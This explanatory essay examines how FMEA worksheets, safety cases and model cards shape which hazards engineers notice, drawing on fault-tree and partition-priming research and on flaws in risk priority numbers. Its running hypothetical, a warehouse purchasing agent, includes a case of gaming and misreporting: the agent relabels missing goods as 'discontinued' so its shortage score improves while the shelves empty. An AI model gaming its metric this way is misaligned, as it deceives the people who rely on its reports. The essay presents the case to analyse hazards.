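# How required safety-analysis templates shape what engineers notice and miss

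## The templates, who requires them, and the claim about attention

A safety-analysis template is a set format of headings, rows or questions in which engineers must record what could go wrong with a system and what they have done about it. Regulators, customers and employers impose these formats on shipbuilders, oil companies, carmakers and, increasingly, developers of artificial intelligence. A form with a space for every part of a machine encourages engineers to think about parts, and may lead them to overlook hazards that have no space of their own. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions, and it can arise even when nothing is broken.

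Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, is a worksheet that lists how each part of a system can fail and with what effect. *Procedures for Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, an annex to the international safety code for fast ferries and similar vessels, includes a blank worksheet with a row for each failure and twelve columns: the equipment's name, function and number, the failure mode (how the failure appears), its cause, its effect nearby and on the whole system, how the crew would detect it, the corrective action, severity, probability and remarks. For a hydraulic line in a ship's steering gear, one of the annex's examples, the analyst enters "external leakage" as the failure mode and loss of steering as the effect on the system, and might list a pressure alarm under detection and a standby circuit under corrective action. Many versions of the worksheet add scores for ranking the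 failures.

Barsalou's *75 Years of FMEAs* (2024) reports conflicting accounts of where FMEA came from. Some credit Ford with inventing it in 1977, though Ford and Toyota were both using it before then. IEEE's reference page, *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, traces it to the US military in the 1940s and a 1949 procedure. Its early users had hardware in mind. NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966), written for the Apollo programme, is a method for analysing hardware items, and the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) explicitly excludes software. The department cancelled that standard in 1998, according to a reader's comment under Barsalou's article, but it still appears as a requirement in military quotations.

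Other requirements are still in force. The International Maritime Organization's *HSC-Code 2000* (2000), which contains the ship annex, calls for an FMEA of certain systems on each high-speed craft before it enters service. A Dutch government database lists the code as valid from July 2002 and still in force. In Britain, the *Guidance on the Merchant Shipping (High Speed Craft) Regulations 2022* (2022) treats the analysis as compulsory, but the annex only recommends the worksheet, describing it as "helpful". Carmakers' suppliers encounter FMEA through the quality standard IATF 16949. IATF (2026), the industry body behind the standard, plans a second edition for mid-2027, with software quality among its five priorities.

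Unlike an FMEA, which is a table, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). The paper divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketches one for an AI model open to anyone with a free account. The scope describes the model, its safeguards and the conditions under which the case holds. The objective is to keep the yearly risk of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not do such harm even if it tried, because it lacks each of a list of dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes test results, a consultation with experts and a report from outsiders who attacked the model. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness.

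Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases*, a talk from the safety consultancy Adelard, traces the idea to Lord Cullen's report on the Piper Alpha oil-platform disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. Both may be roughly right, since a practice can exist in one industry long before a disaster makes it the rule in others. Regulators had traditionally prescribed how to design equipment, and after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to assess their systems as a whole. Safety cases began partly as a way to correct this narrow attention, so a blanket complaint about templates does not fit them well.

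British offshore operators must now submit safety cases, and since the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, higher-risk residential buildings have come to need what Stroud calls effectively the same thing. The newest requirement is for driverless vehicles, for which a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules on 24 June 2026. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes the rules as built around a safety-case approach. According to the summary in *ADS* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), the proposed text requires manufacturers to document a comprehensive safety case. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that the rules would enter into force about a month after adoption. Feakins and colleagues found no comparable body of regulations and standards for frontier AI (the most capable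 general-purpose models), but Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their own safety policies.

The model card is the newest format and usually the shortest. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, as a brief document to accompany a trained AI model. It has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (such as the groups of people or the conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. One of their example cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gives error rates by age and gender. They were concerned that a single accuracy figure can hide poor performance on some groups, so this template, too, was meant to draw attention to something people were missing.

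Hugging Face, the largest public repository of open AI models, encourages people who upload a model to add a model card and supplies a blank one. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required most providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. A voluntary code of practice supplies a form with set fields for this documentation. The leading developers also publish system cards, which are much longer than model cards and cover a model's risks and the steps taken against them.

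### Three kinds of failure

To distinguish these failures, suppose a company assigns an AI agent, a program that takes many steps on its own, to buy stock for a warehouse.

One week the wholesale price feed stops updating, and the agent keeps buying goods whose price has doubled. This is a component fault, meaning that one identifiable part does not do what its designers specified. Repairing the feed solves the problem.

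Now suppose every part works as specified. A forecasting program predicts next week's demand from this week's orders. The agent orders the forecast amount plus one and a half times any change since the previous forecast, to keep the shelves stocked when demand climbs. A promotion lifts the forecast from 100 cases to 110, so the agent orders 110 plus 15, or 125. The forecaster counts that order as demand and forecasts 125. The agent adds one and a half times the new rise of 15 and orders 147.5, although customers went back to buying 100 cases weeks ago. Each rise is half as large again as the last, and a fall would grow in the same way. If the agent had added only half the change, the rises would have shrunk toward zero. This is an emergent failure, which the interaction of parts produces even though each part works as specified. The multiplier of one and a half is dangerous only in combination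 with that forecaster.

In the last version, the company judges the agent on recorded shortages. An item marked "discontinued" cannot count as short, so the agent relabels missing goods as discontinued, and its score improves while the shelves empty. This is a goal-directed failure, in which a system competently pursues an objective its designers did not intend. Making the agent more capable would not help, because it would find more labels to change. Feakins and colleagues count goal misspecification, or setting the wrong objective, as a well-established hazard.

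The stale feed fits easily into an FMEA row, because the ship annex's list of 33 example failure modes includes "erroneous output", in an increased and a decreased version. The other two failures fit badly. Under the 1980 military standard, analysts define an item's failure by its performance parameters and allowable limits, and neither the forecaster nor the buying agent ever goes outside its limits. The relabelling agent also stays within its limits if the only written limit was that recorded shortages stay low.

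Still, an analyst can record either problem. The military standard calls for diagrams of how functions depend on one another and for failure modes at the interfaces between items. The ship annex's list ends with a catch-all for "other unique failure conditions", and the worksheet has a column for remarks. Both procedures consider one failure at a time, but extend the analysis to a second failure where the first would go unnoticed. Reading a blank form can therefore show which hazards would be awkward to enter, but someone has to watch people use the form to learn whether they miss those hazards.

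### Splitting the claim

"Templates narrow attention" runs together three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that templates reduce the number of hazards people find. To test it, a researcher would randomly assign teams with similar experience to two groups, give both groups the same system and the same amount of time, and have only one group use a template such as FMEA. Judges who do not know which team wrote each analysis would then count the distinct, genuine hazards in it. The other group would need to start from a blank page, because comparing FMEA with a rival method that has its own diagrams and prompts would show only which template is better, not whether using a template does harm.

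Another claim is that templates shift attention between kinds of hazard. The same experiment can test it, provided the researcher has a master list of hazards of each kind, some of them perhaps planted in the system on purpose, and settles beforehand how to sort them. The sorting is not trivial. A strict reader could call the warehouse's shortage score a defective component and move the whole relabelling episode into another column. These invented results show why the total and the mix need separate counts:

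| Average hazards found per team | Component faults | Emergent failures | Goal-directed failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No template | 10 | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| Template, outcome A | 20 | 5 | 3 | 28 |
| Template, outcome B | 20 | 3 | 1 | 24 |

The template raises the total in both outcomes, so the claim about numbers is wrong. Component faults also take up a larger share of the list in both. That is not a problem in outcome A, because engineers still catch everything they would have caught without the template. In outcome B, the template causes them to miss other hazards. Readers cannot distinguish the two outcomes if a study reports only percentages.

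The remaining claim is that templates raise confidence more than the analysis warrants. To test this, the researcher asks each team what share of the hazards it believes it has found and compares that with the share it did find. Suppose teams without a template guess 60% and have found 40%, while teams with one guess 90% and have found 60%. The template would have improved the analysis but widened the gap between the teams' guesses and their actual results from 20 points to 30. Reviewers need a separate test because they often approve the system. Two groups of reviewers could read identical findings, one in a completed worksheet and the other in a plain memo. Any difference in their confidence would come from the format.

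The literature on this last claim contains more opinion than measurement, at least for safety cases. Buhl and colleagues report that critics say safety cases give false assurance, that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work, and that practitioners mostly consider them effective. The practitioners' view cannot settle the matter, because they would also say a format works if it had made them overconfident.

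### The case for requiring a form

Defenders of required formats can reply that the realistic alternative to a narrow analysis is often no analysis. The ship annex contains a version of this argument. Builders of traditional vessels could rely on long experience, which had established an acceptable level of risk without anyone having to define it. Large high-speed craft arrived before builders had that kind of experience with them, so the drafters proposed a documented study of failures to help fill the gap. The argument applies fairly well to AI developers, who have even less experience to rely on.

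A written record also remains available after the designers have moved on to other work. The annex's drafters wanted the FMEA to give operators material for training and maintenance. A set format also lets an outsider check for gaps. Under the 1980 military standard, contractors had to list every item they left out of the analysis and say why, examine each failure mode against a minimum set of typical conditions, and document their reasons whenever they decided not to act on a recommendation. A reviewer can dispute an omission on that list, but would have no record to dispute if an engineer had dismissed the hazard in conversation. Buhl and colleagues similarly argue that safety cases are easier for both developers and third parties to challenge when the argument is set out step by step.

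Analyses may also achieve little for reasons other than the template. In the foreword to its 1980 standard, the Department of Defense conceded that probably the greatest criticism of the method was its "limited use in improving designs". It blamed this mainly on analysts working too late and in isolation from the design process. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a similar problem with safety cases, in which the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the safety argument. Changing a form's columns or headings would not fix either problem.

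The reply also points to a limit of the experiments above. When a researcher gives two groups two hours to look for hazards, the result shows how a template affects people who are already doing an analysis. It leaves out projects where nobody would have done one unless a form was required. To measure the benefit of prompting those analyses, researchers would have to compare companies or industries before and after a requirement took effect, and many other things change over such a period.

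## Why a list of causes hides the causes left off it

People who read a printed list of possible causes tend to underrate any cause missing from it, even when the list ends with a line for "all other problems". Psychologists have studied this tendency since the 1970s, mostly with fault trees, which are diagrams that start from an unwanted event, such as radioactive waste escaping from a salt mine, and branch into its possible causes. Analysts rely on fault trees especially for technologies too new to have much accident history. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, point out that these analyses appear objective but involve a good deal of judgement, since someone has to decide how to structure the problem and which branches matter.

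The usual explanation for the tendency starts with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It works fairly well, because common things are usually easier to remember, but it goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples memorable. Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, how often various causes of death occurred. Respondents judged homicide to be about as frequent as death from stroke, which killed about 11 times as many Americans. The two newspapers the researchers checked had printed about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from all diseases.

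A printed list can have the same effect as the newspapers. An engineer reads "battery" and remembers several flat batteries, then reads "fuel system" and remembers a blocked fuel line. "All other problems" gives no such prompt, so the engineer, still thinking of batteries and fuel lines, comes up with few examples. The engineer concludes that other problems are rare and gives them a small share of the total.

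### The car that fails to start

The same three researchers tested this in 1978 with a fault tree for a car that will not start. The full tree had six named branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief, plus a seventh for all other problems. The researchers showed the full tree to 93 college students. They showed another 29 students a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 students a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches.

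Every participant had to think of 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car would not start, and divide the 100 among the branches in their version. The instructions in every version warned that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

If a car's starting system causes a fifth of all delays, it still does after its branch is deleted from the diagram, and those delays now belong under "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of delays to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to all other problems. If students who saw the tree without the first three branches had the same beliefs and noticed what was missing, they should have put 7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 = 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14.0% there.

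A second benchmark helps show how bad that answer is. If readers ignored the missing causes (starter motors, ignition systems and vandals) altogether, they would divide 100% among the four remaining branches in the same proportions as before. Each branch's new share would be its old share divided by 61.1%, the four branches' combined share of the full tree.

| Branch | Full tree | Shorter tree, if readers noticed the gap | Shorter tree, if readers ignored the gap | Shorter tree, students' answers |
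|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 26.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 19.3% | 31.6% | 30.9% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 7.6% | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 46.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% |

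The students answered almost as if they had ignored the gap. With only 29 people, the exact match for the battery must be partly luck, but the overall pattern is clear. Students whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches did slightly better. They should have given 61.1% to "all other problems", would have given 16.7% if they had ignored the gap, and actually gave 22.7%. Their result is perhaps the more surprising of the two, because students with the full tree blamed the battery more than any other cause.

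A follow-up study found the same change in how people divided the risk among causes. More importantly for safety, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of the overall chance that a car would fail to start.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had an average of about 15 years' experience. The 13 mechanics with the full tree assigned 6.0% to "all other problems". The 16 whose tree lacked starting, ignition and mischief assigned it 21.5%, although the full-tree group's answers implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omission as the students.

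That verdict seems a little harsh. Mechanics who ignored the missing causes would have answered 9.7%, and the mechanics' average was about a third of the way from there to the right answer. The students' average on the same shortened tree was only about 4% of the way. The groups of mechanics were small, so a few unusual answers could have moved either group's average a good deal. Still, experience seems to have helped, though the mechanics' error remained large.

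The "right" answers in this experiment came from other people who saw the full tree, not from a count of cars that failed to start. The experiment therefore shows that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which group was closer to the truth. The students with the full tree may have overrated ignition problems because the tree listed them.

### Splitting one cause into two

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, a reprint of their 1978 paper, report evidence for that last possibility. People gave a branch more importance when the researchers presented it as two separate branches, even though the causes were the same.

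Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer an explanation that covers both splitting and omission. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If *s*(A) is the support for A, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

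*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

A general description usually has less support than its parts have when someone names them separately. Suppose an engineer must judge whether software or hardware caused an outage. "A software fault" has a support of 4 and "a hardware fault" has 6, so the engineer puts the probability of software at 4/10, or 40%. A colleague rewrites the software option as "a bad update, an expired certificate or some other software fault". These have supports of 3, 2 and 1. Software now has 6 out of 12, and its probability has risen to 50% although nobody has learned anything new about the outage. (The numbers are invented.)

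"All other problems" is about the vaguest description a form can contain. When the researchers deleted the ignition branch, they moved a specific cause into this vague category, which is the reverse of what the colleague did with software. On this account, students gave too little weight to the missing causes for much the same reason they gave extra weight to a branch that was split in two.

Tversky and Koehler also report that the summed estimates for the parts exceed the estimate for the whole by more when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. The students in the car experiment estimated frequencies, as delays out of 100, so a form that requires probabilities might produce a larger distortion.

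Even when a list is complete, template designers can make one type of hazard seem more important by splitting it into more lines, as an FMEA worksheet does by giving each failure its own row. If a worksheet has 30 lines for sensors and one for "interactions between subsystems", the layout alone could lead a reader to think that sensors are the main danger.

### Forgetting, confusion or trust

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test whether easier recall explains the students' answers better than two other possible reasons, which they call ambiguity and credibility.

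Ambiguity means that readers may not be sure what each branch covers. If the tree has no ignition branch, a student might reasonably put a worn spark plug under "other engine problems". Some of the missing share would then have moved to another branch even though the student had forgotten nothing. This could explain part of the result. A driver who turns the key and hears nothing may well blame the battery for a fault in the starter motor, and the battery's share rose by 16.8 percentage points. But the fuel system's share also rose, from 19.3% to 30.9%, and it is harder to see why anyone would put a broken starter motor there.

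Credibility concerns readers' trust in whoever drew the tree. People who make diagrams of causes normally include the important ones, so readers may infer that any missing cause is rare. That inference is often correct, but it would be a particular problem for required templates, because engineers have good reason to assume that a regulator's form covers what matters. Participants in the car experiment were warned that the list was probably incomplete, which should have weakened this trust somewhat, but they were not told that major causes were missing.

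Russo and Kolzow tested whether trust or recall explains the effect by varying how believable a cover story was and separately recording which causes people could think of. A less believable story should make readers put more under "all other problems" if trust drives the effect. If recall drives it, their answers should depend on the causes they can think of.

An earlier experiment supports the availability explanation. In 1988, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo found that managers also gave too little weight to causes missing from a fault tree, and that they did better when they first generated additional causes of their own. The tree and their reasons for trusting it were the same, but they had more causes in mind. However, the request for more causes could also have hinted that the list was incomplete.

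"Easier to recall" can mean two things, which *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, distinguishes in its title. People may judge by the causes they remember or by how hard it was to remember them. Suppose a form requires ten additional causes and an engineer struggles to find the last four. An engineer who judges by the causes now on the page should take "other" causes more seriously than before, but one who judges by the struggle may decide that there cannot be many more.

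In the same research, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but they still failed to adjust fully for the causes missing from the tree. The mechanics' results were fairly similar, which supports the interpretation that their expertise helped, but only partly.

### The pull towards equal shares

In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) argue that recall, ambiguity and a wish to satisfy the experimenter cannot fully explain such results. They suggest that people start by giving every category on the page an equal share, then adjust the shares to fit what they know, but not enough.

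The car experiment shows how much the starting point could matter. Someone who knows nothing about cars and sees seven branches would give each of them one seventh, so the starting system, ignition, mischief and "all other problems" would together receive four sevenths, or 57%. On the shorter tree, "all other problems" covers all of those causes but is only one of four branches, so it would receive 25%.

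The idea can be written as a weighted average. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, whose aim is to reduce the bias, uses a model of this general kind, which combines a person's evidence for an event with a prior belief that all the events are equally likely. In a simple version, with *k* categories,

judged share = *w* × (share the evidence supports) + (1 − *w*) × 1/*k*,

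where *w* is the weight that the person gives to the evidence. Take a hazard that deserves 5% and an engineer whose *w* is 0.7. On a form with four categories, the engineer's estimate is 3.5% + 7.5% = 11%. On a form with ten, it is 3.5% + 3% = 6.5%. Adding unrelated categories has nearly halved the estimate.

In five studies, Fox and Clemen found this dependence on categories both for separate events and for quantities on a continuous scale. It was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it, even though their work includes drawing up categories and eliciting probabilities.

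A pull towards equal shares does not seem to fully explain the car experiment. The students gave "all other problems" 14.0% on one shortened tree and 22.7% on the other. Both figures are below the 25% that equal shares would produce, so the pull should have raised them. Something else must have lowered them, and the obvious candidate is that the students failed to think of the missing causes. The two effects probably operate together. If so, even a reader who is good at recalling causes would be swayed by the number of lines on the form.

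The categories can also affect people's answers when they are asked for a range instead of a single figure, even though someone who is unsure could give a wide range. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports this effect in two studies in which untrained people gave lower and upper probabilities.

### How well the results have held up

Much of this literature is old, and psychologists have since had trouble repeating many well-known findings. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four studies that Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich published in 2003. The original studies were small, with between 20 and 74 people in each group. Ding and Feldman recruited 603 Americans online and fixed their methods in advance.

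These studies varied the wording of questions to suggest different categories. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, so dividing the probability equally gives Sunday a one-half chance. Asking which day will be hottest, and how likely it is to be Sunday, suggests seven possibilities, so an equal share is one seventh. In another of the 2003 studies, people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated a job candidate's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with wording that reminded people of the other candidates.

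Ding and Feldman judge their replication mostly successful. Wording shifted people's estimates in most of the tasks, including the one about the job candidate, but by less than in the original studies. One of the three questions in the opening study gave no consistent support for this effect, and neither did the study of decisions, in which some participants could win a real reward. In the original 2003 version of the decision study, 23% of people chose the riskier option under the two-way wording and 11% under the other wording.

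The failure of the decision study matters here because a safety analysis is supposed to lead to decisions, such as whether to add a second pump. A form could distort an engineer's estimates without changing what the engineer does. Other research on choices has had mixed results. Ding and Feldman describe an experiment in which experienced human-resources staff saw job applicants grouped by a characteristic such as nationality or university, and tended to spread their selections across the groups they were shown. They also describe two attempts to repeat a study of how people choose sweets from several bowls, only one of which succeeded.

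This replication tested the effect of categories, not the effect of omitting branches from a fault tree. Support for the omission effect comes from the 1978 researchers' follow-up, the results from mechanics and managers, and the Hebrew University's comparison of people with different levels of knowledge. These groups differed a good deal in background, so the basic finding seems reasonably secure, but the size of the effect among working engineers is much less certain.

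### From a car diagram to a safety analysis

The students in the car experiment received a finished tree and divided 100 delays among its branches, without having to find any hazards themselves. An engineer filling in a template has to come up with the failures, and might think of an ignition fault while inspecting the ignition system even if the form doesn't mention it. The results therefore bear most directly on whether templates make people too confident. They are especially relevant to a manager or regulator judging whether a completed analysis covers enough, because the students did a similar task.

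The experiments also don't show that lists favour component faults, because most of the branches the researchers deleted were parts of the car, such as the battery and the ignition system, and readers neglected those too. If a list contained only ways that parts can interact, readers would presumably neglect broken parts. Any bias towards components must come from the people who write the list and the headings they choose.

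Slovic and colleagues give examples of what expert analysts leave out. Designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, engineers had treated several safety systems as independent, but their control cables ran close together, so a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. In both cases the analysts missed a connection between parts, which a list of parts would omit. Because the researchers picked these cases as illustrations, the cases don't show how often experts miss connections compared with ordinary breakdowns.

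Engineers can be overconfident without any template, so a template that leaves a team overconfident may be adding to an existing problem. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1976 exercise in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, all seven would miss about once in 128 attempts.

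The largest gap between the experiments and practice is that each participant worked alone and briefly, while a team may spend weeks on an analysis. Working together for longer could reduce the effect, since an electrician and a software engineer will remember different failures, and someone may later think of a cause that everyone missed at first. But the effect could also persist or grow if all the members work from the same form, because they would share its prompts and gaps and might take their agreement as evidence that they had covered everything.

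## How an FMEA worksheet divides a system into rows and scores

An FMEA team writes its own list, unlike the people in the fault-tree experiments, who judged one that someone else had written. The worksheet's columns influence what the team lists, starting with how the team splits up the system.

### Parts, functions and failure modes

In a handbook on chemical process hazards, the US Department of Energy (DOE, 2004) tells teams to set the system's boundaries and then follow the process from one component to the next, listing every way a component can fail before moving on. One of its examples is a valve that lowers the pressure of the nitrogen in a supply system for hydrogen fluoride, which is toxic and corrosive. Slightly shortened, the entries are:

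| Failure mode | Causes | Effect | How staff would notice | Existing protection | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve open too far | Internal malfunction, operator error, calibration error | High pressure ruptures the vaporiser and releases hydrogen fluoride | Pressure gauges | Relief valves | II (critical) |
| Valve closed too far | Internal malfunction, operator error, calibration error | No hydrogen fluoride reaches the process | Pressure gauge | None | IV (minor) |
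| External leakage | Leaking valve seal | Wasted nitrogen or, if severe, the same as "closed too far" | Sound, pressure gauge | None | IV (minor) |

Teams normally judge effects as if the existing protection had failed, so the relief valves do not make the effects in the first row less severe. Operator error appears only as a cause of something the valve does. DOE notes that FMEAs do not usually examine people's mistakes separately.

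Each row starts with a component failure, such as a valve malfunction. DOE acknowledges that FMEAs rarely cover harm that could arise while a system operates successfully. A team working through the warehouse's components one by one would miss the runaway orders, because it would find no failure mode to enter for either the forecaster or the buying agent.

An emergent failure fits on the worksheet if the team splits the system by function and starts at a high enough level. Besides the hardware approach, the Department of Defense's 1980 standard allowed a functional approach, in which analysts list a system's outputs and ask how each could go wrong, usually starting with the whole system and working down. A warehouse team could begin with "keep customers supplied", enter "orders grow every week" as a failure mode, and look for causes until someone noticed how the ordering rule reacts to the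 forecast.

An FMEA worksheet can miss goal-directed failures because of what a team writes in the function column. Since 2019, car suppliers have had a joint handbook from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, and its German counterpart, the VDA. The handbook advises writing each function as a verb and a noun that describe something measurable, according to the Japanese Standards Association's corrections to the *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2020). For the buying agent, a team might write "limit recorded shortages". A failure mode is a way of not meeting the requirements, as the trade magazine Quality Digest explains. The agent that relabels missing goods as discontinued meets this requirement better than an honest agent would. The company's mistake is in the function it wrote down, but the columns to the right only cover ways of falling short of that function.

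Relabelling stock would count as "unintended functionality", which the handbook lists as a type of failure along with loss, degradation and intermittency of function. But an analyst looking for losses of function can work from the functions already written down, whereas they have to imagine the unintended ones.

FMEA is an awkward fit for software. Unlike a pump, software does not wear out, but it may contain a flaw from the day it is installed that causes trouble only under a particular combination of inputs and internal conditions. NASA's software handbook describes software FMEA as the hardware method with software components in place of hardware ones, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doubted that the method carries over so easily. For *Research Information Letter 1002*, NRC staff consulted a panel of specialists in 2010 and reviewed more than 150 documents. They found six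 ways of doing software FMEA but no sound technical basis for requiring any of them.

NRC staff also merged existing lists of failure modes for digital safety systems into one generic list. They thought designers could use it, but warned that it might not be suitable for deciding how safe a system is, because a particular system could fail in ways not on the list. These conclusions rest on expert judgement and reading, not on a trial of teams using the method.

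### Combinations of causes

An FMEA can cover combinations of failures as well as single ones. DOE's worksheet for a system that chlorinates cooling water has a row in which two internal valves stick open and a relief valve then releases chlorine into the air. The Department of Defense also told contractors to identify multiple failures that could be catastrophic. The British *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* goes too far when it lists as a limitation that the method can analyse only single-point failures.

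The difficulty is finding combinations of failures. DOE estimates that a team can analyse two to four items of equipment an hour. Suppose a system has 100 parts with three failure modes each. At three parts, or nine rows, an hour, the team fills in 300 rows in about 33 hours. But there are 44,550 possible pairs of failures in different parts, and analysing them at the same rate would take 4,950 hours. That is more than two years of full-time meetings, not counting combinations of three failures.

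DOE therefore describes FMEA as an inefficient way to list combinations of failures. Engineers originally developed fault trees to supplement it by showing how the failures on a worksheet could combine to cause a particular accident. Even a complete list of pairs would leave out the warehouse's runaway orders, because every pair would consist of two broken parts.

### The trouble with multiplying ranks

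Many worksheets add three scores from 1 to 10: severity (*S*), occurrence (*O*), meaning how often the failure is likely to happen, and detection (*D*). A high *D* means that the failure is hard to detect. The team multiplies them to get a risk priority number, or RPN:

RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*.

The risk priority number (RPN) is supposed to show which failures to deal with first. A failure scored 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection gets an RPN of 40, while one scored 4 on all three gets 64. A team that ranks failures by RPN would therefore deal with the moderate problem before the one that could kill someone.

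This happens because the scores are ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. The choice of numbers is arbitrary, yet it affects which failure ranks higher. If the scale's designers had labelled the top severity level 20 instead of 10, the levels would still be in the same order and describe the same accidents, but the deadly failure would score 80 and overtake the moderate one.

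The scales in one medical FMEA suggest how much ranks can distort differences in probability. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses an occurrence scale that runs from below 0.01% to above 5%, so failures in the top category are at least 500 times as common as those in the bottom one. Its scale for the chance of missing a failure runs from below 1 in 10,000 to above 1 in 5, a factor of at least 2,000. On a scale of 1 to 10, the highest and lowest ranks differ by a factor of only ten.

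Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, adds that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different RPNs, which are unevenly spaced, with none between 900 and 1,000. Very different failures can therefore have the same RPN. In one of Wheeler's examples, a hazardous fault that strikes one vehicle in three without warning, and that engineers have a moderately high chance of catching during design, scores 360. A flaw in fit and finish that also affects one vehicle in three, but that engineers cannot catch during design, gets the same score. An RPN of 360 is higher than those of 862 of the 1,000 combinations.

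Wheeler calls RPNs "utter and complete nonsense", and *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". A limited defence is that a failure at least as bad as another on all three scales, and worse on one, will always have a higher RPN. Multiplication can misrank two failures only when one is worse in one respect and better in another, but those are the cases in which a team most needs help.

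According to Quality Digest (2020), earlier practice gave engineers some protection against the worst results by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. Wheeler's solution is to score each scale from 1 to 5 and write the scores side by side as a three-digit code, with severity first, so that a 511 ranks above a 455. This avoids multiplication, but a severe failure that is very rare and easy to catch will always outrank a slightly less severe one that is common and almost impossible to detect.

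AIAG (2019) announced that the new handbook would replace RPN with "action priority" tables. Teams still choose the three scores, but they look up the combination in a table instead of multiplying the scores. Gray (2019), in slides titled *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, explains that the tables give most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection, and rate action priority as High, Medium or Low. For a High rating, the team must improve its controls or record why the existing ones are adequate. For a Medium rating it should do one or the other, and for a Low rating it may improve its controls. SAE International (2021) has since added the method to its own FMEA standard.

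The handbook's table for design work rates both the 10, 2, 2 failure and the 4, 4, 4 failure Low. The tables therefore no longer rank the milder failure above the deadly one, but they don't rank the deadly one higher either. That is reasonable if the rating is meant to show whether the team should do more, since a deadly failure may need no further work if it is already rare and easy to catch. But the rating is only as reliable as the team's judgment on those two points.

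An engineer commenting on Wheeler's article thought the argument about scores left out the biggest problem. Most failure modes, the engineer wrote, are complex and hard to capture in the FMEA format that customers demand. Wheeler conceded in the same discussion that before production, when there are no data, an imperfect FMEA "beats the alternative of doing nothing".

### Scoring the warehouse agent

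Suppose the warehouse's safety team thinks of both the stale price feed and the relabelled goods and gives each a row. The scores are invented but plausible.

| Item and function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | *S* | *O* | *D* | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price feed: report wholesale prices | Prices stop updating | Supplier's server fails | Agent overpays for stock | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 |
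| Buying agent: limit recorded shortages | Agent marks missing goods as discontinued | Discontinued goods cannot count as short | Shelves empty while the agent's score improves | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |

The feed has stalled several times, and staff usually notice within days from the size of the bills. Nobody has seen the agent relabel anything, so the team gives relabelling a low score for occurrence. The team also scores it low for detection, because staff check a sample of "discontinued" goods against suppliers' catalogues every week. The feed gets the higher RPN, so the team fixes it first.

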